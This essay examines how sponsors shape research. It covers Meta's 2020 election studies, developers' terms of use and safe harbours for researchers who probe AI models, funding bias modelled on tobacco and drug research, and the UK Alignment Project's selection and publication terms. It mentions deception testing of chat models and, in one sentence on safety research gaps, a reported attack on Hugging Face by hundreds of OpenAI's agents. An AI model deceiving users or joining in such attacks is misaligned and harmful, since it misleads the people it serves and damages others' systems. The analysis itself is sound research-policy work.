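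Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. This made practical sense because experiments are quicker to analyse, and the academics agreed. But the first headlines largely cleared Facebook of blame. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, described the results as further evidence that its platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought he had gone beyond the findings. The academics had no power over Meta's publicity, though their objections persuaded the company to delay Clegg's statement until the papers were out.

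### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

A more serious problem with one of the three experiments emerged in September 2024. The experiment, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, had compared Facebook's normal feed, which an algorithm arranges, with a feed that puts the newest posts first. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent smaller in the normal feed than in the other, which made the algorithm look like a good filter. But while the experiment was running, Meta introduced the 63 temporary measures against harmful content described earlier, so the algorithmic feed being tested was not Facebook's usual one.

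Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated the effect from a separate set of Meta's data and found that untrustworthy sources' share of all news views fell by about 24 per cent in the months after the election. As a rough calculation, if the simple feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the normal feed contained about 59. Without a 24 per cent cut it would have contained about 78, so the algorithm's advantage could shrink from 41 per cent to 22 per cent.

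The true correction could be smaller, because the drop began in early November, almost halfway through the experiment. It could also be larger, because a surge in false claims about the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. So the letter gives good reason to doubt the size of the published figure, but it doesn't prove that Facebook's usual algorithm was no better than the simple feed.

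The original authors stood by their conclusions. They replied that they had compared the simple feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and had warned in the paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Wagner recalled that Facebook had announced changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much. *Science* published an editorial about the dispute but decided the paper didn't need a correction, as Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports.

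There is no evidence that Meta introduced the measures to influence the study. It had an obvious reason to worry about false claims of voter fraud after the election. But preregistration bound only the academics, and Meta could change its platform without recording the changes where readers could find them. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, notes that a leaked congressional memo, which he helped write, describes only 12 of the 63 measures. One of them demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud, and Meta switched it off on 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment ended.

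An openness requirement for AI research could make the developer keep a dated log of every change to the model and its safeguards during a test, and release the log with the paper. Readers of the deception study would then know whether the developer had tightened its safeguards that month. A dishonest developer could leave out a change, but that would clearly breach the agreement, whereas Meta's silence broke no rule of the study.

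The check on Meta by Bagchi and colleagues also relied on data from Meta, which by 2024 hadn't updated the dataset for two years. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* points out that academics in other fields can often generate their own data, while social media companies have exclusive control of theirs. Researchers can sometimes work around this. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, discusses an experiment that rearranged people's feeds without the platform's cooperation. Changing how much partisan hostility people saw changed their feelings about the other party. The experiment tested a different intervention from the 2020 studies, so it doesn't refute them, but it is the sort of independent evidence they lacked.

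### Terms of use and safe harbours

Outsiders can check a released AI model more easily than Facebook's algorithm, since anyone can open an account and question it. But the developer's terms of use may forbid the questions needed to check a finding. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a group of researchers listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta among the companies whose terms often prohibited research into weaknesses such as jailbreaks. A company could suspend a researcher's account, often with no formal way to appeal.

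An account suspension can ruin a replication. Suppose an outsider repeats the deception study and the developer closes the account after 30 conversations, four of them deceptive. The confidence interval then runs from about 5 to 30 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish the 15 per cent rate from the 6.6 per cent rate that excludes the doubtful cases. The outsider may also have lost a tool needed for other work. Many researchers would not try, and nobody would know about the checks they didn't do.

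Researchers may also fear a lawsuit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, has caused trouble for people who test ordinary software. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts getting around digital locks, hampered security research so much that researchers sought and won an exemption. The closest AI example in the 2024 post is OpenAI's claim that the *New York Times* had in effect hacked its model to gather evidence for a copyright suit. That dispute was between two companies, so it is weak evidence that a developer would sue a university over a safety test, but a university's lawyers might still advise against taking the risk.

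A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account from suspension. This second promise is harder to keep because testing a safeguard looks much like trying to defeat it. The 2024 group suggested that companies could approve researchers in advance, with an impartial body reviewing applications, or at least review suspensions that seem unfair.

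Either promise would make it easier to check a sponsored finding without joining the sponsor's programme, but a lot would depend on the conditions. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a security researcher had acted in good faith, which offers little reassurance to a researcher whose findings would embarrass them. A developer that writes the rules for reporting flaws could also use them to delay publication. A safe harbour also doesn't restore access to a withdrawn model or let outsiders examine the internals of a current one.

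Some companies responded, including OpenAI, which extended its existing protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025), Longpre and Appel called for wider protection, including a commitment not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the rules. They also proposed a central body to pass each reported flaw to every affected developer and, after a delay, to the public, which would make it harder for one company to bury a report.

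Researchers who probe models still seem to lack general protection. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours to developers and policymakers, and in November Adan and colleagues described lost access and legal threats as risks of probing models. Researchers therefore have to read each developer's terms and hope the developer interprets them generously.

### Open-weight models

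Researchers can avoid many of these problems by studying open-weight models. The developer can't change or withdraw a downloaded copy, and anyone who has one can look inside it or retrain it without an account. If the deception group had tested such a model and released its prompts, code and transcripts, outsiders with enough computing power could do everything in the table. Their conversations wouldn't match the originals word for word, because model output is usually partly random, but the deception rate should be about the same.

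Testing open-weight models reveals little about the most advanced closed models. In the joint British and American test of July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 fell well short of the best US models, so nobody could learn how dangerous those models were by testing Kimi. A developer's product also includes safeguards and instructions outside the model that affect how the product treats users.

Open-weight models are more useful for checking a method. If two teams of graders can't agree on which of an open model's answers are deceptive, we have little reason to trust the same grading on a closed one. Passing this check is weaker evidence that the method works on a closed model, because a more capable model may recognise a test that the open model didn't. A funder could still require grantees to run each test on at least one open-weight model as well as the closed model they want to study.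 Outsiders could then check the whole method on the open model, even if they had to trust the researchers about the closed one.

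## Who chooses the questions and the researchers

Openness requirements apply only to studies that someone has already chosen to fund. A sponsor can comply with them and still bias a whole field by paying for more of the research it expects to like. The literature will then be lopsided even if the researchers are honest, publish everything and share their data.

### A tilt without a false result

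Suppose researchers test chat models for deception in two ways. In quiz tests, they ask factual questions and look for false answers. In task tests, they give the model a long job and check whether it lies about what it has done. There are 50 studies of each kind. Deception is reported in 40 of the task studies (80 per cent) and 10 of the quiz studies (20 per cent), which is half of all the studies.

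A developer then pays for another 100 quiz tests, which find deception at the same rate as before. Now 30 of the 150 quiz tests report deception, as do the same 40 task tests, so the share of the literature that reports it has fallen from 50 to 35 per cent (70 of 200 studies). If a foundation that wanted to raise the alarm had paid for 100 extra task tests instead, the share would have risen to 65 per cent.

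All 200 papers could be unclassified, public and easy to check. Openness helps if every paper describes its method and names its funder, because a careful reader could then sort the papers by method and see that the rates were still 80 and 20 per cent. But a minister who hears that almost two thirds of the studies found no deception will probably not ask how many of them used quizzes.

The shift is larger if the money attracts researchers who would otherwise have run task tests. If half of the task tests become quiz tests, there are 25 task tests and 175 quiz tests, and the share falls to 27.5 per cent.

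### How selection changes a field

The idea of industrial selection, described earlier, comes from a model in Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Simulated scientists run experiments to test whether a drug is better than the alternative. They share the results and update their beliefs. Some of their methods favour the drug more than others do.

A company funds the scientists whose methods favour its drug and otherwise leaves them alone. The money lets these scientists run more experiments, so they publish more. The research community rewards productive scientists, and newcomers tend to adopt their methods. Over time the favourable methods become more common, and the community can settle on the wrong answer even though nobody has altered a method or a result to please the company.

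The model assumes that scientists disagree about methods, that the company can tell which methods favour it, and that the field rewards output. AI safety seems to meet all three conditions. It is a young field with few settled methods, and a developer can try several tests on its own AI system before deciding whose work to support. The model is less realistic about criticism, since real scientists argue about methods and sometimes abandon bad ones.

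Holman and Bruner's historical example is a group of heart drugs that doctors gave to people who had survived a heart attack. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which the earlier studies may have measured accurately, and many researchers treated that suppression as a sign that the drugs would save lives. Companies had good reason to fund those researchers. A large publicly funded trial then counted deaths, and in 1989 its organisers stopped giving patients two of the drugs because more than twice as many people were dying on them as on a placebo.

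They also conclude that independent money can make the problem worse. If a neutral public funder in the example above paid for 100 more studies and divided them according to past output, it would fund 25 task tests and 75 quiz tests. The share reporting deception would stay at 35 per cent, and the funder would have unknowingly reinforced the developer's choice. If it split the money equally, the share would rise to 40 per cent.

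*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), by James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner, models a sponsor that doesn't need to fund anyone. Simulated scientists compare two options, one of which is better, and share their results. Policymakers run no experiments but hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on genuine studies that happen to make the better option look worse. The policymakers treat these studies like any other evidence, and can become confident of the wrong answer even while the scientists are reaching the right one.

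In this selective sharing, the propagandist withholds no results and only chooses which public studies to publicise. It works best when studies are small. Suppose a model deceives users in 10 per cent of conversations, and 40 groups each examine 20 conversations. The chance that a group finds no deception is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so about five groups will find none, and a developer can send those five papers to every legislator. If eight groups had examined 100 conversations each, each group's chance of finding none would be about one in 38,000, and the developer would almost certainly have nothing to send.

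A policymaker who knew where the papers came from might discount them, though the basic model doesn't allow for this. Policymakers in the model also do better if they hear from more scientists directly. A funder could therefore protect its research by paying for fewer, larger studies and for someone to summarise all of them. A publication right would not hinder the propagandist, who needs published papers.

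### The tobacco industry's research council

American tobacco companies used both methods for decades. In 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, they announced a joint body to fund research, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a respected geneticist and former university president who thought heredity might explain much of lung cancer. A board of outside scientists reviewed proposals. Over more than 40 years, the council gave hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers, many at leading universities, who published thousands of papers.

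Much of this was good basic science on how cancer and heart disease develop, and relatively little of it tested the effects of cigarettes. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists who held council grants in 1989 and found that they overwhelmingly thought smoking caused serious and often fatal disease. But the industry could still point to their work as proof that it was looking for the truth and that the causes of cancer were uncertain.

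Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a related tactic, "industrial distraction", in which a company funds sound research into other causes of the harm its product does. The tobacco industry promoted work on asbestos and lung cancer, and Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on obesity and lack of exercise. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, and these papers contain no errors to correct.

The board of scientists was an early example of a selection firewall, which keeps the sponsor out of decisions about individual grants. It left a large gap, because the council also paid for "special projects" that didn't go through the board. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the industry's lawyers had been closely involved in choosing these projects, partly to produce evidence and expert witnesses for lawsuits. The companies also decided how much the council could spend and what it was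 for.

Unlike the tobacco companies, which denied a danger that their own scientists had recognised, several AI developers say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. But a developer can benefit from choosing which research to fund without denying any risk. It could pay for research on dangers it expects its own techniques to solve, and leave others to fund research on dangers that would require it to sell less.

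Social media companies have already shifted attention in this way, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Facebook argued in a study that users contributed more to polarisation than its algorithm did. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or facilitated research on labels and "nudges" that discourage users from sharing bad content. Such research may be useful, but it treats users' behaviour as the problem.

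### What is known about AI research

The broadest measurement comes from Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. They checked the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 for funders. The share with industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public and nonprofit bodies funded 51 per cent of papers between 2018 and 2022.

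Those numbers understate the influence of industry-funded papers. By the study's measure, 12 per cent of them were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. This looks like the feedback in Holman and Bruner's model, where money makes research prominent and that prominence shapes the field. But companies may instead be choosing strong researchers, or giving them computing power that leads to better papers. The study can't separate these explanations.

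Gnewuch and Ruas treat their funding figures as a lower bound, because researchers don't always acknowledge a sponsor. The database also lacked NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so they replaced it with another. The data stop in 2022, before most of the current boom in AI investment. Above all, the study covers AI research in general and counts papers and citations. It doesn't test whether industry-funded papers reach conclusions that suit their funders, which the Cochrane review did test for drug trials.

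Two other studies look at which safety topics companies choose. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on three subjects that they expected companies to keep having little incentive to study: building deliberately misaligned models to learn from them, designing systems to be safe from the start, and the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The lack of research on interacting systems looks more serious now that hundreds of OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face together. Developers have published more on deliberately misaligned models since the study ended, so its findings are partly out of date.

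*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six US universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Little research covered uses such as medicine and finance, or features that might make a product addictive.

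These gaps may exist because companies avoid questions that could lead to lawsuits or lost sales, or because they do the research they are best placed to do, since only a developer can experiment on a model during training. Both studies count published papers, so a company that studied addictive features in secret would look the same as one that never studied them.

### Philanthropic money

Foundations could fill such gaps, but a few donors provide most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has been the largest funder for years. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. In a 2025 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving listed the research areas it hoped to support and what it wanted to see in each. Funders commonly publish such lists,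 which help applicants, but a list from a funder this large can set the agenda for the field.

AI companies' staff could soon become a larger source of funding. All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to Dario Amodei, and other employees have pledged shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and has said it will fund work to make society resilient to AI. Transluce already relies on gifts from employees of both companies. These donors may care a great deal about safety and attach no conditions, but the value of their gifts depends on the success of the companies the recipients study.

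A donor with a strong view can also select for alarming results, as in the example of the extra task tests. Foundation staff who think AI is very dangerous may sincerely believe that methods that find danger are better. Critics of AI safety research often suspect this, and an openness requirement doesn't resolve their concern, because each grantee's paper could be flawless even if the donor favored grantees likely to find danger.

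### Dependence and capture

Most of this evidence shows that researchers depend on a sponsor for money, models or computing power. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that the centre of AI research has moved from universities to private laboratories with better access to data, computing power and talent. They worry that universities will find it harder to question or reproduce work on systems they don't control. But dependence on a company doesn't make a result wrong. Two researchers at Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, and other scientists can check those predictions in a laboratory.

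Showing sponsor capture would require evidence of a lasting tilt in the sponsor's favour. Researchers could look for one by gathering many studies of the same models and comparing the results by funder within each method. If 20 per cent of quiz-test studies find deception regardless of funder, but developers fund nearly all the quiz tests, the tilt comes from the selection of methods. If 10 per cent of developer-funded quiz-test studies find deception, compared with 30 per cent of other quiz-test studies, the cause probably lies within the studies, such as a difference in access, design or analysis.

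Researchers' earlier work would provide another clue. A scientist who ran quiz tests for years before receiving a developer's grant didn't adopt them because of the grant. If scientists regularly switched from task tests to quiz tests soon after receiving one, that would suggest pressure, or at least an incentive. Comparing the proposals a sponsor funded with those it turned down would show most directly whether it avoids certain questions, but outsiders can rarely do this because funders seldom publish rejected proposals.

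A missing topic is weak evidence of sponsor capture unless good researchers wanted to study it and couldn't get money. Nobody seems to have checked this for AI safety on a useful scale, so the evidence doesn't justify confidence that sponsors have or haven't captured the field.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists to fund research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. The fund started in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its original backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Canada's AI Safety Institute, UKRI and ARIA. In February 2026 the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the fund had grown to more than £27 million. The new members were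 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several smaller philanthropic and investment funds.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The fund now lists 16 backers, so no single company can easily dominate it. The companies aren't entirely separate, though, because Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic.

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101, and the fund supported 60. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes the selection process. Research Sponsors, who are AISI experts and not representatives of the companies, judged the initial applications and then spent several weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A panel independent of the Research Sponsors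 assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions.

An expert who has helped write a proposal will tend to favour it, so using a separate panel at the end is sensible. But about 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came before that independent panel saw any proposals. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage and that unsuccessful applicants would receive no individual feedback. A rejected researcher whose idea threatened a backer's interests would therefore have no way to know whether that had mattered. Because most applicants failed, the researcher would probably be wrong to assume it had.

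OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects the fund can support. The timing supports this. Full proposals were due in October 2025 and AISI planned to notify applicants in November, but OpenAI didn't announce its grant until the following February. The call for proposals had already closed by then, so OpenAI probably didn't shape it unless the company was involved before the announcement.

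The fund's rules, however, are less strict than OpenAI's statement. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Companies in the coalition were therefore allowed to judge proposals, but AISI's announcement of the winners doesn't report which funders did so or which projects each funder paid for. OpenAI's promise also covers only OpenAI, and Anthropic had been a backer since before applications opened.

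The advisory board creates other connections. Its members include a Google DeepMind scientist, the head of Redwood Research and Zico Kolter. The government describes Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he has also chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Another member, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants. The published selection process gives the board no vote, and leading experts with no ties to the field are hard to find. Still, the UK government says that the board leads the project, so AISI should explain which decisions board members took part in.

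The backers' shared interests may matter most in setting the fund's scope. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two challenges: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Both are important, and progress on either would help a developer build and sell more powerful models. One selection criterion also asks applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators. A study of whether a particular company should stop training its next model would be a poor fit. The scope isn't narrow, since the fund accepts non-technical projects and work on new threats. Other funders can also pay for research on regulation.

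The three funded projects that AISI uses as examples don't appear to have been chosen to please developers. LawZero is working on a system with as little capacity to act for itself as possible, while developers are selling agents that do long tasks alone. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for controlling AI, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make training more predictable. But AISI picked these examples itself, and three projects out of 60 are too few to rule out a bias toward developers in the overall selection.

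### The fund's terms on publication

AISI told applicants it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project, and advised them to check with the funder before releasing results. Companies that received venture capital instead of a grant might face further limits to protect commercial or sensitive information. These terms are a weaker promise of openness than the duty to inform the public in AISI's earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants.

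The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes a template for the grants that the British government funds itself. Under it, researchers own their results and can spend grant money on publishing them. They don't have to publish, and they don't need the department's approval for a paper. AISI's *How to apply* says that these terms aren't negotiable and that other funders may set different ones. Anthropic's or Microsoft's terms could therefore be better or worse, and applicants couldn't compare them in advance.

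Some clauses in the template would worry a researcher with an embarrassing result. DSIT can change the scope of the research with reasonable notice, but the researchers can't. Either side can end the grant on 30 working days' notice without giving a reason. The department can also stop payment and demand its money back if an employee of the grantee "otherwise brings the Authority into disrepute" during the project. This clause is probably meant for fraud and scandal, and the department must offer a chance to fix the problem if it thinks a remedy is possible. But a paper showing that the government's own safety tests were useless might also damage the department's reputation, and the template makes no exception for research findings, though a single sentence could add one.

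A firewall protects the choice of projects only while the sponsors keep funding them, and the future of the fund is uncertain. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

### Research that would not otherwise exist

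Defenders of sponsored research can reply that without sponsors, the research often wouldn't be done at all. The average Alignment Project grant was about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution paid for roughly 12 projects. Without that money, the researchers on those projects might have worked on something unrelated to safety. OpenAI says in its announcement that it wants to support ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, and research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working.

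The reply is strong when the sponsor's money adds research without displacing any. In the example, all 40 alarming task tests remained in print alongside the developer's 100 quiz tests, and the extra studies might reveal something useful about false answers. A reader who weighs the methods separately knows more than before. The reply is weaker when researchers abandon other questions to follow the money, or when readers merely count papers. It is unclear how much displacement occurs in AI safety. Some is likely because the field is short of experienced people, but the Alignment Project was also meant to attract mathematicians and economists who had never worked on alignment.

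A developer can also offer researchers model access and technical support, which public money can't easily buy. The AI company Thinking Machines provides both for up to six months, with regular check-ins, through its *Safety Research Grants*. It judges proposals partly on whether their tests measure what they claim to and on how easily others could reproduce them. Those are good criteria, but the company applies them itself, so a researcher whose test would embarrass the company has to ask it for the means to run the test.

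### Ways to separate money from choice

The remedies below are meant to keep a sponsor's money while reducing the sponsor's control over who gets it. Any of them can be combined with an openness requirement.

| Remedy | What the sponsor gives up | What it can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | A direct link between its money and a project | The fund's scope, and whether the fund survives |
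| Selection firewall | A say in individual grants | Who selects, and any grants it makes outside the fund |
| Levy | The freedom to stop paying | The politicians who set the levy |
| Lottery among sound proposals | The final choice | Who applies, and what counts as sound |
| Several independent funders | The power to leave a question unfunded everywhere | Its own grants |
| Published list of rejected topics | Secrecy about what it turned down | The decision itself |

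Pooling money works best when the sponsors want different things. The tobacco companies' council was a pooled fund, but its sponsors all sold cigarettes. The US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study vehicle pollution. It is a better model because a regulator and the companies it regulates share the cost, and neither has much to gain from a study the other can dismiss as biased. The Alignment Project has a similar mix of governments and companies, although the governments also want AI companies to invest in their countries.

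A firewall that keeps sponsors out of grant selection should cover the call for proposals and the shortlist as well as the final vote. For the Alignment Project, that would mean removing each funder's right to score applications, or at least publishing which funders used it. Sponsors would also have to avoid making separate private grants on the same subject, as tobacco companies made through their special projects.

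A levy would address the risk that sponsors threaten to stop paying. Italy has required drug companies to pay 5 per cent of their spending on promotion to doctors into a fund for independent research. A government could charge large AI developers a similar fee, perhaps based on their spending on computing, and give the money to an independent body. This would strongly protect research from developers but not from the government, which could appoint the body's members or take the money for something else. Developers also wouldn't have to provide access to their models unless the law separately required it.

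Some research funders, including New Zealand's Health Research Council and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, have used lotteries to choose among proposals that passed a quality check. If the Alignment Project had drawn its 60 winners at random from the 101 on the shortlist, no funder could have steered the final choice. But a lottery preserves any imbalance among the entrants. If three quarters of the sound proposals are for quiz tests, about three quarters of the grants will be too.

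The definition of "sound" therefore matters. *Open Science and Modified Funding Lotteries Can Impede the Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Paul Smaldino, Matthew Turner and Pablo Contreras Kallens, 2019) describes a simulation in which funding lotteries among proposals that met a standard of rigour reduced false discoveries, especially when scientists also published more negative results and peer review improved. Without funding that rewarded rigour, openness made the published literature more accurate but did less to improve scientists' methods. The simulation dealt with bad methods rather than sponsors favouring certain projects, but it suggests that funders shouldn't expect openness to correct a bad way of choosing projects.

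Several funders that decide separately are probably the best protection against a question being neglected, because a researcher rejected by one can apply to another. Pooling money dilutes each sponsor's influence, but sixteen backers who share one shortlist give applicants only one chance. A government could reduce this problem by putting part of its budget into a pool with developers and keeping the rest for questions that developers wouldn't fund, such as whether their products are addictive. Separate funders would waste some effort on duplicate reviews, and they would need to differ in outlook, since five foundations advised by the same few experts would make much the same choices.

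The easiest remedy would be a list of rejected topics. AISI could sort its about 740 unsuccessful applications into broad subjects and publish how many it had received and funded in each, without naming anyone or revealing their ideas. If it had rejected nearly every proposal to study harm to users while funding most of those on training methods, outsiders could ask why. There might be a good reason, such as weak proposals. The list would miss questions that researchers never proposed because they assumed no sponsor would pay. The only way to find those is to ask researchers what they would study if sponsors had no preferences.
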